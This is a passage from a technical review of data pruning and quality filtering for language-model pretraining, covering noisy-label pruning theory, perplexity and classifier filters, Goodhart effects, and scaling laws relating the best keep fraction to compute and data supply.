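Ayed and Hayou's remedy is to fill part of the kept set with a random sample of the rejected examples and give those examples more weight. Suppose a builder wants to keep 200,000 of a million examples and fill 10% of those places at random. The score selects 180,000 examples, and the other 20,000 are drawn from the 820,000 it rejected. Each of the 20,000 counts 41 times in the loss, because it represents 41 rejected examples. In the noisy simulation, this method needed between a third and a half as much data as random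 pruning to reach the same error. But random pruning still did better when only 10% of the data was kept, and on images the corrected methods did not always beat it by a significant margin. Ayed and Hayou leave open whether such a correction can make error fall faster than the power law as the amount of data grows.

### When the labels are wrong

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, build wrong labels into the theory. They again use a linear classifier and random inputs, but now there are three arrows. One represents the truth, another the generator that labels the training data, and the third the oracle that scores examples for pruning. The generator's quality ρ is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the truth, and the oracle's quality ρ* is defined in the same way. The generator's error rate is

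`error = arccos(ρ) / π`

so a generator with ρ = 0.95 gets about 10% of labels wrong.

The paper's main theorem compares pruning rules that keep the same fraction of a very large dataset. It assumes that the oracle is nearly perfect and that each rule selects examples by their distance from the oracle's boundary. Keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error if the generator is also nearly perfect, but keeping the easiest gives the lowest error if the generator makes mistakes.

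The generator makes most of its mistakes near the boundary. When ρ is 0.95, an example 0.1 standard deviations from the true boundary has the wrong label 38% of the time, compared with about 0.1% of the time for an example one standard deviation away. A rule that keeps hard examples therefore keeps mislabeled examples along with informative ones.

The theorem doesn't show whether discarding examples is better than keeping them all. Dohmatob and colleagues tested this in simulations with small and large datasets and good and poor generators, varying the share of examples they kept. Keeping everything gave the lowest error in three of the four combinations of dataset size and generator quality. A small set of hard examples gave the lowest error only when the dataset was large and the generator was good. They compared only hard and random selections, so keeping easy examples might still beat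 using the full dataset when labels are poor.

They found a similar switch on ImageNet, using one model both to label the images and to score them. Keeping the easy examples worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, but keeping the hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. In the second case, accuracy came close to that of training on the true labels. Because one model did both jobs, the switch could have come from better labels, better scoring or both.

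An oracle can also check labels and reject any it disagrees with, which removes the main danger of keeping hard examples. When Dohmatob and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model on its own labels, accuracy declined if they used all the data but held steady if they kept only hard examples with valid labels. They use this version of the theory to explain why small sets of difficult problems can improve a model's mathematical reasoning.

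The formulas match simulations with an average relative error of 1.8%, but the simulations use the same linear setting as the formulas. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) extends the theory to many more loss functions, types of label noise and ways of weighting examples. Pruning is the extreme case of weighting, in which some examples get no weight. The extended theory has the same switch between easy and hard examples, and a regime in which keeping the hard ones is optimal.

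### Pruning text by perplexity

Pretraining text has no separate labels and no obvious boundary from which to measure a margin, so difficulty is usually measured by perplexity under a reference model, a language model trained beforehand to score the text. Low perplexity means that the text was easy to predict, as boilerplate is. High perplexity is harder to interpret, because a difficult proof can have it and so can a garbled table that no amount of training would make predictable.

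In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this on 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl that had already gone through basic filters. They kept 10% to 70% of the text, taken from the bottom, middle or top of the perplexity ranking, and trained a new model on each selection. The easiest text, with the lowest perplexity, gave the worst results. With a 52-billion-parameter reference model, keeping the middle 50% lowered the test perplexity of a 124-million-parameter model by 0.97% compared with using everything, and keeping the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. Ranking by EL2N or a memorization score, which both take more compute, worked about as well as random pruning.

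A 1% reduction in perplexity is only about 0.01 nats of loss, whereas Sorscher and colleagues put the gain from ten times the data at 0.6 nats. It is more striking that half of the text, or even 30%, was enough. Marion and colleagues also report a gain of 1.5% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At that size, however, some randomly pruned datasets also beat the full one, so the selection can't explain the whole gain.

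The reference model doesn't have to be large. *Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) used one with 125 million parameters to prune data for models with 1 billion and 3 billion. It tested pruning on two corpora: the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources such as code, legal text and scientific papers, and Dolma, which is mostly Common Crawl. It measured the average score on 33 question-answering tasks, again scaled so that random guessing scores 0.

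| | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Share of general web text | 16% | 81% |
| Best half to keep | Highest perplexity | Middle perplexity |
| Gain with 1 billion parameters | 1.89 points | 1.51 points |
| Gain with 3 billion parameters | 2.04 points | 0.59 points |
| Reduction in steps to match the unpruned model, 1 billion / 3 billion | 1.31 / 1.45 times | 1.29 / 1.14 times |
| Gain with 1 billion parameters after five times the training | 1.74 points | 0.84 points |

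The best selection rule for one corpus could worsen a model trained on the other, so keeping the hard text does not work for every corpus. The gain also varied by skill. Scores on symbolic problem-solving fell in all four comparisons, dropping from 4.88 to 2.91 for the 3-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. Pruning had cut the shares of code and scientific papers in the Pile to a third or less of their original values, probably because their regular structure makes them easy to predict.

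Pruning also stopped helping when data was scarce. Ankner and colleagues limited the available text so that models had to train on it repeatedly. Keeping half the data helped only when training required at most two repetitions of the full dataset, or four of the pruned one. As in the perceptron result, pruning needed a surplus of data, though the cause here is probably that text becomes less useful as it is repeated.

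Perplexity on held-out text was a poor way to judge pruning. On the Pile, pruning raised the 1-billion-parameter model's test perplexity from 7.83 to 8.51 even though its task scores improved. The test text came from the original mixture, but the pruned model had trained on a different one. Marion and colleagues relied mainly on test perplexity, so their small gains may understate the benefit of pruning. *Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models* (2024), however, scored text by its information content and found that removing up to 60% of it gave better perplexity than the full dataset, as measured on a separate news corpus.

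### Scaling in language models

None of these experiments shows better-than-power-law scaling in language model pretraining. To show it, researchers would have to train on pools of many sizes, reduce the keep fraction as the pool grew, and find that the loss fell faster than a power law. Marion's and Ankner's teams each trained models of only two sizes and did not vary the pool in this way. Ankner and colleagues cut training steps by a factor of 1.14 to 1.45, which is useful, but a power law with a better constant would produce the same savings.

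Later work still describes language models with power laws. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* cites the result of Sorscher and colleagues but models the loss of data-limited language models as a power law. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) keeps the usual formula and adds a parameter for data quality. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits scaling laws to more than 500 models and expresses the benefit of better selection as a multiplier on compute. That benefit may not last. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that unfiltered Common Crawl beat five filtered versions when the models were large enough and trained for long enough, although the filters selected for language and quality, not difficulty.

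The perceptron theory suggests one reason exponential scaling would be hard to reach with text. If the probe mislabels 5.6% of inputs, cutting a large dataset to less than about a quarter of its size brings no further benefit. Perplexity can't distinguish a passage that is hard to learn from one that is impossible to predict, so it is probably a much less accurate measure of difficulty than that probe.

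## Filtering web text with a quality classifier

Many builders of web corpora now score each page by the estimated probability that it came from a collection they already trust, rather than by perplexity. This score is a measurable proxy for the quality they want. Filtering by it has improved models a great deal, but filtering too strictly can make them worse.

### From reference set to kept pages

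OpenAI filtered Common Crawl this way for GPT-3. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter from its published description. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a reference set of text that seems good. The rebuilt filter used 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, which contains web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and upvoted.
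2. Train a classifier to distinguish the reference set from ordinary web text, in this case 240 million words of Common Crawl. The classifier learns a weight for each word or short phrase, adds up the weights in a document and converts the total into a probability. It was right about 91.7% of unseen documents.
3. Score every page in the pool with that probability.
4. Keep the pages with the highest scores.

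The classifier learns to tell a reference set from a sample of web text, without individual pages being labeled good or bad. The web sample represents low quality even though it contains many good pages, so "quality" here means whatever distinguishes the reference set from the web as a whole. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) reports that GPT-3's filter discarded about 98.7% of its web data.

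### Gains in DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu

The best evidence that classifiers help comes from *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which assembled a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. It fixed the model and training recipe at each of several sizes, so that differences in score would come from the data. At 1.4 billion parameters, a model trained on text filtered only by rules and deduplication averaged 27.5 on 22 tasks. This is the baseline that SemDeDup had failed to improve. Keeping pages that a language model rated as helpful raised the average to 28.6, and keeping text with low perplexity raised it to 29.0. The best method, at 30.2, was fastText, a simple classifier that uses only words and pairs of adjacent words.

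The choice of reference set turned out to matter more than the sophistication of the classifier. The best one combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and popular posts from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. These are the results for models with 6.9 billion parameters:

| Reference set | Share of pages kept | Average on 22 tasks |
|---|---|---|
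| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 |
| No classifier (RefinedWeb) | – | 36.9 |

A longer run with 2.6 trillion tokens reached 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. That was 6.6 points above the best earlier model with open training data, and the run used 40% less compute. The training data also included code and mathematics datasets, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the filter.

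For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face defined quality as educational value instead of choosing a reference set. It had Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. The prompt emphasised school-level knowledge, because otherwise the model tended to favour highly technical pages. Hugging Face then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings and ran it on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. Keeping pages with a predicted rating of at least 3 left about 9% of the tokens. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens, the filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

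### Pipelines in 2026

More recent pipelines still use classifiers but rely less on a single cutoff. Li and colleagues at Meituan compared five corpora by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens from each. The model trained on their own corpus, CuraWeb, had the highest average score on ten benchmarks, at 48.1%. The DataComp-LM model averaged 46.3%, and the FineWeb-Edu model came last with 44.3%. CuraWeb's lead over DataComp-LM was about the same after training on a trillion tokens.

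The CuraWeb pipeline scored each page separately for qualities such as knowledge, reasoning and practical helpfulness, then combined these into one quality score. This score made up 60% of the page's sampling weight. The other 40% was a diversity score, which was higher for pages from sparse and unusual regions of the embedding space. Pages with higher weights were more likely to enter the corpus, and the only fixed cutoff was a low minimum for quality.

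For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues sorted pages into 24 topics and ranked each page only against others on the same topic. A classifier that scores science pages above sport pages therefore can't remove sport from the corpus. They also varied how often pages repeat. One of their example curves drops the bottom 40% of a topic and repeats the top 5% seven times.

The American company Reflection tested the older classifiers on a small set of pages that it had picked by hand to be difficult. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the DataComp-LM classifier ranked a good page above a bad one about 65% of the time. FineWeb-Edu's classifier did so 52% of the time, barely above chance, and Reflection's own did so 91% of the time. Replacing the DataComp-LM classifier with Reflection's gave the same loss on general web text with about a quarter less compute. Reflection kept 45% of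 the English web text that remained after rule-based filtering and deduplication, partly because the best share to keep grew with the size of the training run.

### When stricter filtering hurts

If the score measured quality well, stricter filtering would always give better data, as long as enough data remained. Gao tested this with a fastText classifier that used OpenWebText2 as its reference set. As in GPT-3's filter, a page was kept if a random number exceeded 1 minus its score, so some low-scoring pages got through. A page with a score of 0 had a 1 in 2 chance of being kept at the loosest setting and a 1 in 256 chance at the strictest.

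The six settings discarded between 41% and 93% of pages, but every training set was 40 GB, so a shortage of data can't explain the results. Assuming that kept and discarded pages were equally long, the strictest filter started with almost 600 GB of raw text and the loosest with about 70 GB.

Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on 13 tasks. Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. Results on some tasks were too noisy to show a trend, but most of the others followed this pattern. The strictest filter was almost never the best, and accuracy peaked at different levels of filtering for different tasks.

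Gao attributes the decline to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down when people use it to control something. The paper has one version in mind, called regressional Goodhart. Suppose that a page's score S is its true quality Q plus an unrelated error E, both normally distributed and measured from their averages. Pages with a score of s then have an average quality of

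`E[Q | S = s] = s · var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E))`

If quality and error vary equally, a page that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point above average in quality, and the other point is error. Stricter filtering still raises quality in this model, though by less than it raises the score, so the model can't explain why accuracy fell. The filter must also have removed something the language model needed.

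In a second experiment, Gao looked for what the filtered data was missing by using another classifier to estimate how much of each training set resembled BookCorpus2, a collection of books. Junk pages look nothing like books, so removing only junk should have increased the book-like share. Instead, the share stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60% of pages, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts followed a similar pattern but began to decline earlier. Both declines began before accuracy fell on a related task (predicting the last word of passages from novels for books, and answering biomedical questions for abstracts).

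The order of events fits Gao's explanation, but the test has a weakness. The second classifier was trained to distinguish books from OpenWebText, so it will rate text that looks more like OpenWebText as less like books, even if the filter discards no books.

DataComp-LM supports Gao's conclusion at a larger scale. Keeping the 10% of text most similar to OpenWebText2 gave a score of 34.7, below the 36.9 for RefinedWeb with no classifier. But with the instruction-style reference set, keeping 10% worked better than keeping 20%. How much filtering is too much therefore depends heavily on the reference set.

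### The score as a likelihood ratio

It is tempting to assume that the top-scoring pages are the ones most like the reference set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is wrong. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of reference and web documents, gives a page x the score

`s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)) = r(x) / (1 + r(x))`

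Let p_ref(x) and p_web(x) be the probabilities of drawing page x from the reference set and from the web pool, and let r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_web(x). Ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by this likelihood ratio. A page can have a high ratio because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare in the web pool.

Suppose that a builder collects good material about Python and that the web pool contains only four kinds of page.

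| Kind of page | Reference set | Web pool | Ratio | Score | Top 25% of pool | Top 5% of pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum answers | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.75 | 80% | 0% |
| Tutorials | 20% | 4% | 5 | 0.83 | 16% | 80% |
| Worked exercises | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.95 | 4% | 20% |
| Adverts and menus | 0% | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Keeping the top quarter removes all the junk. Keeping the top 5% also removes every forum answer. Forum answers make up most of the reference set, but they are also fairly common on the web, so the classifier scores them lower than tutorials and exercises. A sample of the same size could have matched the reference set's proportions exactly by taking 3% of the pool as forum answers and 1% each as tutorials and exercises.

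The same example shows how stricter filtering can raise the loss on the reference set. If a model learned the kept pages perfectly, its loss on the reference set would be a constant plus the KL divergence between the reference set and the kept pages. If we count only the kind of page, this divergence is 1.58 nats for the whole pool and 0.19 for the top quarter. For the top 5% it is infinite, because the model would give forum answers zero probability. A real model's loss would be high but finite.

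Nait Saada and colleagues found this U-shaped curve in practice. They trained 350-million-parameter models on filtered portions of RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus, always keeping enough text to avoid repetition. With four of their five reference sets, the loss on the reference set fell and then rose as they kept less text. For two of these, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter. But accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, generally kept improving as the filters got stricter. The main exception was a reference set of mathematical web pages, where accuracy dipped with the strictest filters.

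To explain how benchmark scores could improve while the loss got worse, they divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the top-scoring part but sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring part. The classifier was in effect filtering the reference set as well as the web, and the part it scored highest was closer to the benchmark. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on that top tenth improved its ARC-Easy score, but fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the whole set did not.

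They also tried importance sampling, which chooses web pages so that their mix matches the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference, it gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but worse benchmark scores. When the reference set was ARC-Easy itself, importance sampling gave the better benchmark score.

Trusted text is thus not necessarily the best to train on, and *DataComp-LM* reports a similar result. Replacing a third of an ordinary web corpus with sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers raised its score from 23.7 to 25.9, but doing the same to the classifier-filtered corpus lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9.

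Nait Saada and colleagues argue that filtered web text can even beat the high-quality reference set. A model trained on the top 1% of the web scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the reference set. But the reference set was the top 20% of the same web corpus, as ranked by an earlier classifier, so the experiment compares strict filtering with looser filtering, not with a hand-curated collection.

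They conclude that classifiers are useful mainly for removing bad pages at scale, and they advise against selecting a tiny "golden" subset. Their ARC-Easy results don't support this advice well, since accuracy often kept rising long after filtering had presumably removed most of the junk. Better support comes from a separate experiment in which they split the web corpus into bands by score, trained a model on each band and tested every model on all the bands. Models trained on an average band did better on the top 5% than a model trained on the top 5%, possibly because the average pages were more varied.

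### What earns a high score

A classifier can use any feature that separates the reference set from the web, including ones that have nothing to do with quality. Nait Saada and colleagues found that their classifier gave short pages higher scores because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages. Removing the shortest OpenOrca texts did not fix this. The bias disappeared only when they also used shorter web pages as negative examples in training.

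GPT-3's filter had the opposite bias. Gururangan and colleagues ran their replica of it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, doubling the length raised the score by about 9 percentage points, and using "I" or "you" lowered it by about 5. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas also tended to score higher. The scores did not correspond to the factual reliability of news sources or success in literary awards.

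A more careful definition of quality still misses some problems. Li and colleagues at Meituan rated the five corpora for educational value, knowledge and similar qualities. FineWeb-Edu had the highest overall rating, 0.61 compared with 0.52 for CuraWeb, but the lowest benchmark average of the five. Almost half of its pages came from three subject areas, compared with about a quarter for CuraWeb. Each page may deserve its rating, but scoring pages individually doesn't measure whether the corpus has too many of the same kind.

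### Selection from a fixed pool

Optimization pressure is a measure of how far selection or training has pushed a distribution towards high proxy scores. This can be expressed as the KL divergence from the original distribution. For a filter that keeps the top fraction f of pages, it is

`KL(kept ‖ pool) = ln(1/f)`

Keeping 10% of pages therefore applies 2.3 nats of pressure, and keeping 1% applies 4.6. The fraction kept, f, also limits the damage, because filtering can make any kind of page at most 1/f times as common as before. If one page in a million fools the classifier, such pages can make up at most one in 100,000 of the top 10%.

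*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, warns that quality classifiers rank leaked benchmark questions near the top, so keeping only the top 5% of a corpus can make them about 20 times as common. Some of the benchmark gains from filtering could therefore come from memorization. Li, Fang and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU from their filtered corpus and trained again. MMLU accuracy went from 51.8% to 52.7%, so leaked questions don't seem to explain their gain on that test.

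The limit holds only because the filter doesn't change the pages it chooses among. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without altering the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6% to 7% of the pages went from failing the filter to passing it. Some rewritten pages may have been clearer, but the classifier was meant to judge educational content, which had not changed.

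Training a language model on filtered text does not make spammers rewrite their pages to pass the filter, though they could. Reinforcement learning, in contrast, changes the text that the grader scores.

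## How the best filter changes with compute and data supply

The experiments on filter strictness by Gao and by Nait Saada and colleagues always left enough text for the whole training run. Builders of large models often don't have enough text to filter that strictly. Keeping the top 10% of Nemotron-CC, a web corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, leaves 630 billion, but large models commonly train on 15 trillion or more. Training on 15 trillion tokens would mean repeating the selected text about 24 times. A looser filter would supply more new text, but of lower quality. The better choice depends on how quickly good text loses its value with repetition and on how much compute the builder has.

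### How repetition uses up text

Muennighoff and colleagues studied repetition in language models and found that about four epochs cost little, meaning that the repeated text is worth nearly as much as new text. Beyond that, as Mohri and colleagues report, the returns diminish. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, describe the underlying law as one that converts repeated text into a smaller amount of new text. If U is the number of unique tokens and each pass is worth a fraction δ of the one before, then k passes are worth

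`U_eff = U · (1 + δ + δ² + … + δ^(k−1))`

With a made-up δ of 0.9, four passes over a corpus are worth one pass over new text 3.4 times its size, and twenty passes are worth one over new text 8.8 times its size. The multiple never exceeds ten, however many passes are made. Ankner and colleagues' pruning experiments fit the four-epoch figure, since keeping only half the text stopped helping once a model had to repeat that half more than four times. These results apply when the whole corpus is repeated evenly. Accidental duplicates repeat only a few passages, which can do more harm.

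### A small good pool against a larger mixed one

Goyal and colleagues studied the choice between repeating good data and adding worse data, which they call the quality-quantity trade-off, in models that match images with captions, not in language models. From 128 million image-caption pairs collected from the web, a popular filter kept the roughly 10% whose captions best fit their images. After training on 128 million examples, or ten passes over the filtered set, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average across 18 tasks than the one trained on unfiltered data. Beyond about 450 million examples, or 35 passes over the filtered set, the model trained on unfiltered data scored higher.

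Their formula starts from an ordinary scaling law for the error y after n examples,

`y = a·n^b + d`

where d is a floor and b is a negative number that measures how useful the data is. The further b is from zero, the faster the error falls. They then assume that b shrinks towards zero with each pass, so that on pass k it is

`b_k = b · (1/2)^((k − 1)/τ)`

τ is the half-life, the number of further passes after which the data is half as useful. In the paper's fit to its own pool, b was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pairs and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. After four passes, the best tenth had become less useful than the fourth-best tenth was on its first pass.

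Suppose a small pool has 10 million good examples, with b at −0.18 and a half-life of four passes (an assumed value that roughly fits the fall just described). A mixed pool has 40 million examples, from the small pool and three worse ones, with an average b of −0.14. Under Goyal and colleagues' rule for combining equal pools, the half-life grows in proportion to the number of pools, so the mixture's is 16 passes. Pass k multiplies the error above the floor by the ratio of n at the end of the pass to n at the start, raised to the power b_k. For example, the second pass over the small pool doubles n, so it multiplies this error by 2^−0.151, or 0.90. The table assumes that both models had the same error after their first million examples and gives the error above the floor as a share of that starting value.

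| Examples seen | Passes over small pool | Error with small pool | Passes over mixed pool | Error with mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 66.1% | ¼ | 72.4% |
| 40 million | 4 | 54.8% | 1 | 59.7% |
| 80 million | 8 | 52.1% | 2 | 54.4% |
| 120 million | 12 | 51.3% | 3 | 51.6% |
| 160 million | 16 | 51.0% | 4 | 49.8% |

The small pool's examples are less useful than the mixed pool's from the third pass on, but because of the small pool's early lead, the mixed pool doesn't catch up until about 127 million examples. In the real data, according to the fitted curves, the best choice was the top 10% of pairs up to about 100 million examples, the top 20% up to 350 million and the top 30% after that. Goyal and colleagues calculated the curves for these combinations from the separate tenths, then checked them against models trained on the combinations.

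The numbers probably don't transfer to text. A mixture has a longer half-life because image-caption models compare each image with many captions during training, so doubling the pool quadruples the possible comparisons. Next-token prediction doesn't use such pairs. If the mixture's half-life were also four passes, it would not catch up until about 190 million examples. Image-caption models also commonly train for 30 to 40 epochs, while language models rarely train for more than three or four.

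### Fitted laws for the keep fraction

Language models may favour looser filters as compute grows even if they never repeat any text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, by Mizrahi and colleagues, ranked web pages by their similarity to questions from ten benchmarks. It then compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of tokens, assuming an unlimited supply. The unit of compute was the arithmetic operation, and a training run takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. For a budget of C operations, the best percentage to keep was

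`F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ · C^0.25`

on Nemotron-CC, and

`F = 6 × 10⁻³ · C^0.14`

on DCLM-RefinedWeb, a pool that DataComp-LM built by applying rules to Common Crawl. These formulas give the following values.

| Compute (operations) | Nemotron-CC | DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4% | 4% |
| 10^21 | 7% | 5% |
| 10^22 | 13% | 7% |
| 10^23 | 22% | 10% |

Ten times the compute thus raises the best keep fraction by a factor of 1.8 on one pool and 1.4 on the other. One possible reason is that Nemotron-CC has less poor text to remove. It was deduplicated more thoroughly, and language models had rephrased about 30% of its text.

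The trend depends more on model size than on training length, and a small model seems to need strictly filtered data however long it trains. When Mizrahi and colleagues held the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only added training tokens, the best fraction of data to keep grew with the number of tokens to the power 0.13. It stayed below 30% at every budget under 10^24 operations.

The ranking questions and the test scores came from the same ten benchmarks, which limits what the laws can show about general ability. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the top 10% of DCLM-RefinedWeb by this ranking averaged 66.5 on those benchmarks, compared with 64.8 for a model trained on data selected by DataComp-LM's classifier. On 39 other tasks, it scored 44.2, no better than a model trained on unfiltered data and below the classifier model's 46.3. For a builder who cares about those other tasks,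 a looser filter might become the best choice much earlier.

Nait Saada and colleagues looked for a similar trend with ordinary quality classifiers and several reference sets. They found none once they allowed for noise, although they write in the heading of their appendix on the subject that the best threshold varies with compute. They suggest that the results differ because Mizrahi and colleagues extrapolate, and the values at 10^23 operations are extrapolated from scaling runs that stopped at 6 × 10^21. But Nait Saada and colleagues' largest training setting, 1.3 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, used only about 9 × 10^20 operations. Mizrahi and colleagues found that the top 3% was the best of their four options below 10^21, so Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments may have been too small to show the shift.

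### A quality term in the scaling law

Instead of asking how much to keep, *Scaling Laws Revisited*, by Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, asks how much a given amount of damage costs. It adds a quality parameter Q to a standard scaling law with N parameters and D training tokens:

`L = A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ) + E`

Q is 1 for clean data and falls towards 0 as the data gets worse. A, B, E and the three exponents are fitted constants. In the experiments, Q was the share of texts left intact. The researchers took between 100 million and 10 billion tokens of C4 and damaged up to half the texts by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. They trained one small model design on every combination of dataset size and quality, and estimated β as 0.396 and γ as 0.401.

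They interpret a γ below 1 as a sign that models withstand moderate damage better than theory predicts. However, γ is not the exponent that determines how much the data is worth. The formula treats a damaged dataset as equivalent to

`D_eff = D · Q^(γ/β)`

clean tokens, and here γ/β is about 1.01. If a fifth of the texts are damaged, the dataset is therefore worth about 80% of its size, as if the damaged texts were absent. A perfect filter would save the compute spent on them but would not lower the loss. For translation from English to German, where the damage consisted of blanking out half the tokens in a sentence pair, γ/β was about 0.69. Half-damaged data was then worth 62% of its size, so the damaged pairs still taught the model something.

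These results cover one model size per task and only random damage. A page with random words is easy to recognise as noise, unlike a fluent page with a wrong answer.

### Training on unfiltered Common Crawl

Mohri and colleagues tested whether filtering helps when compute is plentiful and text is limited. They could not train repeatedly on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl pool, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. On the smallest sample, they compared unfiltered text with the output of five filters.

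| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these and several similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that survive deduplication and DataComp-LM's quality classifier | 2.1% |

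The experiments covered models of several sizes, trained for widely varying numbers of passes over the data. The models were evaluated by their average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of text written by language models. None of these resembles raw web text, so the evaluation, if anything, favoured models trained on filtered data.

With 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample didn't seem likely to catch up with the first four filtered sets. With 330 million or more, it started behind but beat all five filtered sets after enough training, and it overtook them earlier as the models grew. A model with a billion parameters trained on unfiltered text reached the lowest loss, 3.37. Three easy benchmarks showed roughly the same pattern, with more noise.

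The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which could have made the comparison unfair. Mohri and colleagues therefore enlarged that filtered set to 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb set contained. Large enough models still did better when trained on the unfiltered sample.

They then added junk to the unfiltered text, either made-up words of three to eight random letters or additional web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds hurt the smallest model, but they did less damage as model size increased. At 330 million parameters, the shuffled pages improved results after about 11 billion training tokens, except in the most extreme mixture, which had eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. The model trained on that mixture was still improving when training stopped.

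Shuffled pages can help because they still show which words occur together. A scrambled page about Python lists can teach a model that "duplicates" and "dict" are related. To benefit, the model must also keep this text from worsening its predictions on ordinary pages, which it can do once it has seen enough of a page to tell whether it is shuffled. The model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage at the first token, where it had no earlier text to judge by.

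The same paper uses a simple theoretical model to explain why size matters. In the model, a linear network has to learn several tasks whose inputs never overlap. The network's rank, a measure of its capacity, limits how many separate patterns it can represent. If the rank is high enough, the network fits every task exactly and the junk tasks do no harm. Otherwise, the tasks compete for capacity and the error rises.

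### How much compute no filter would take

Larger pools delay the point at which unfiltered text beats filtered text. With a billion-parameter model, unfiltered text beat RefinedWeb after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model, it did so on the smallest sample but never on the largest. The delay can't grow indefinitely, because the loss may start to rise again after about 100 passes, and unfiltered text may then never overtake RefinedWeb.

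Mohri and colleagues extrapolated these crossing points to the full pool in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four epochs. Under both assumptions, they predicted that unfiltered Common Crawl would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10^30 operations. With four epochs, that would mean a model of roughly 170 trillion parameters. The fits are very close to straight lines on a logarithmic scale, but they extend from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger.

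For comparison, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations each to train, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, McCandlish has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The projected crossing point is thus at least 10,000 times the compute of most of these runs. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest runs will use 10^29 operations by 2030, which is still only a tenth of the compute at the crossing point.

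Other extrapolations give very different answers. Mizrahi and colleagues' law for Nemotron-CC, extended far beyond its data, predicts that keeping 100% of the pool becomes best at about 4 × 10^25 operations, while their law for DCLM-RefinedWeb puts that point at around 10^30. Both pools had already been through basic cleaning, so keeping all of either one is less extreme than keeping all of raw Common Crawl. The finding that the best filter depends on the ratio of compute to text is more dependable than these estimates. A builder with a small supply of text in one language or specialty could reach the point where no filter is best long before anyone reaches it for the whole web.

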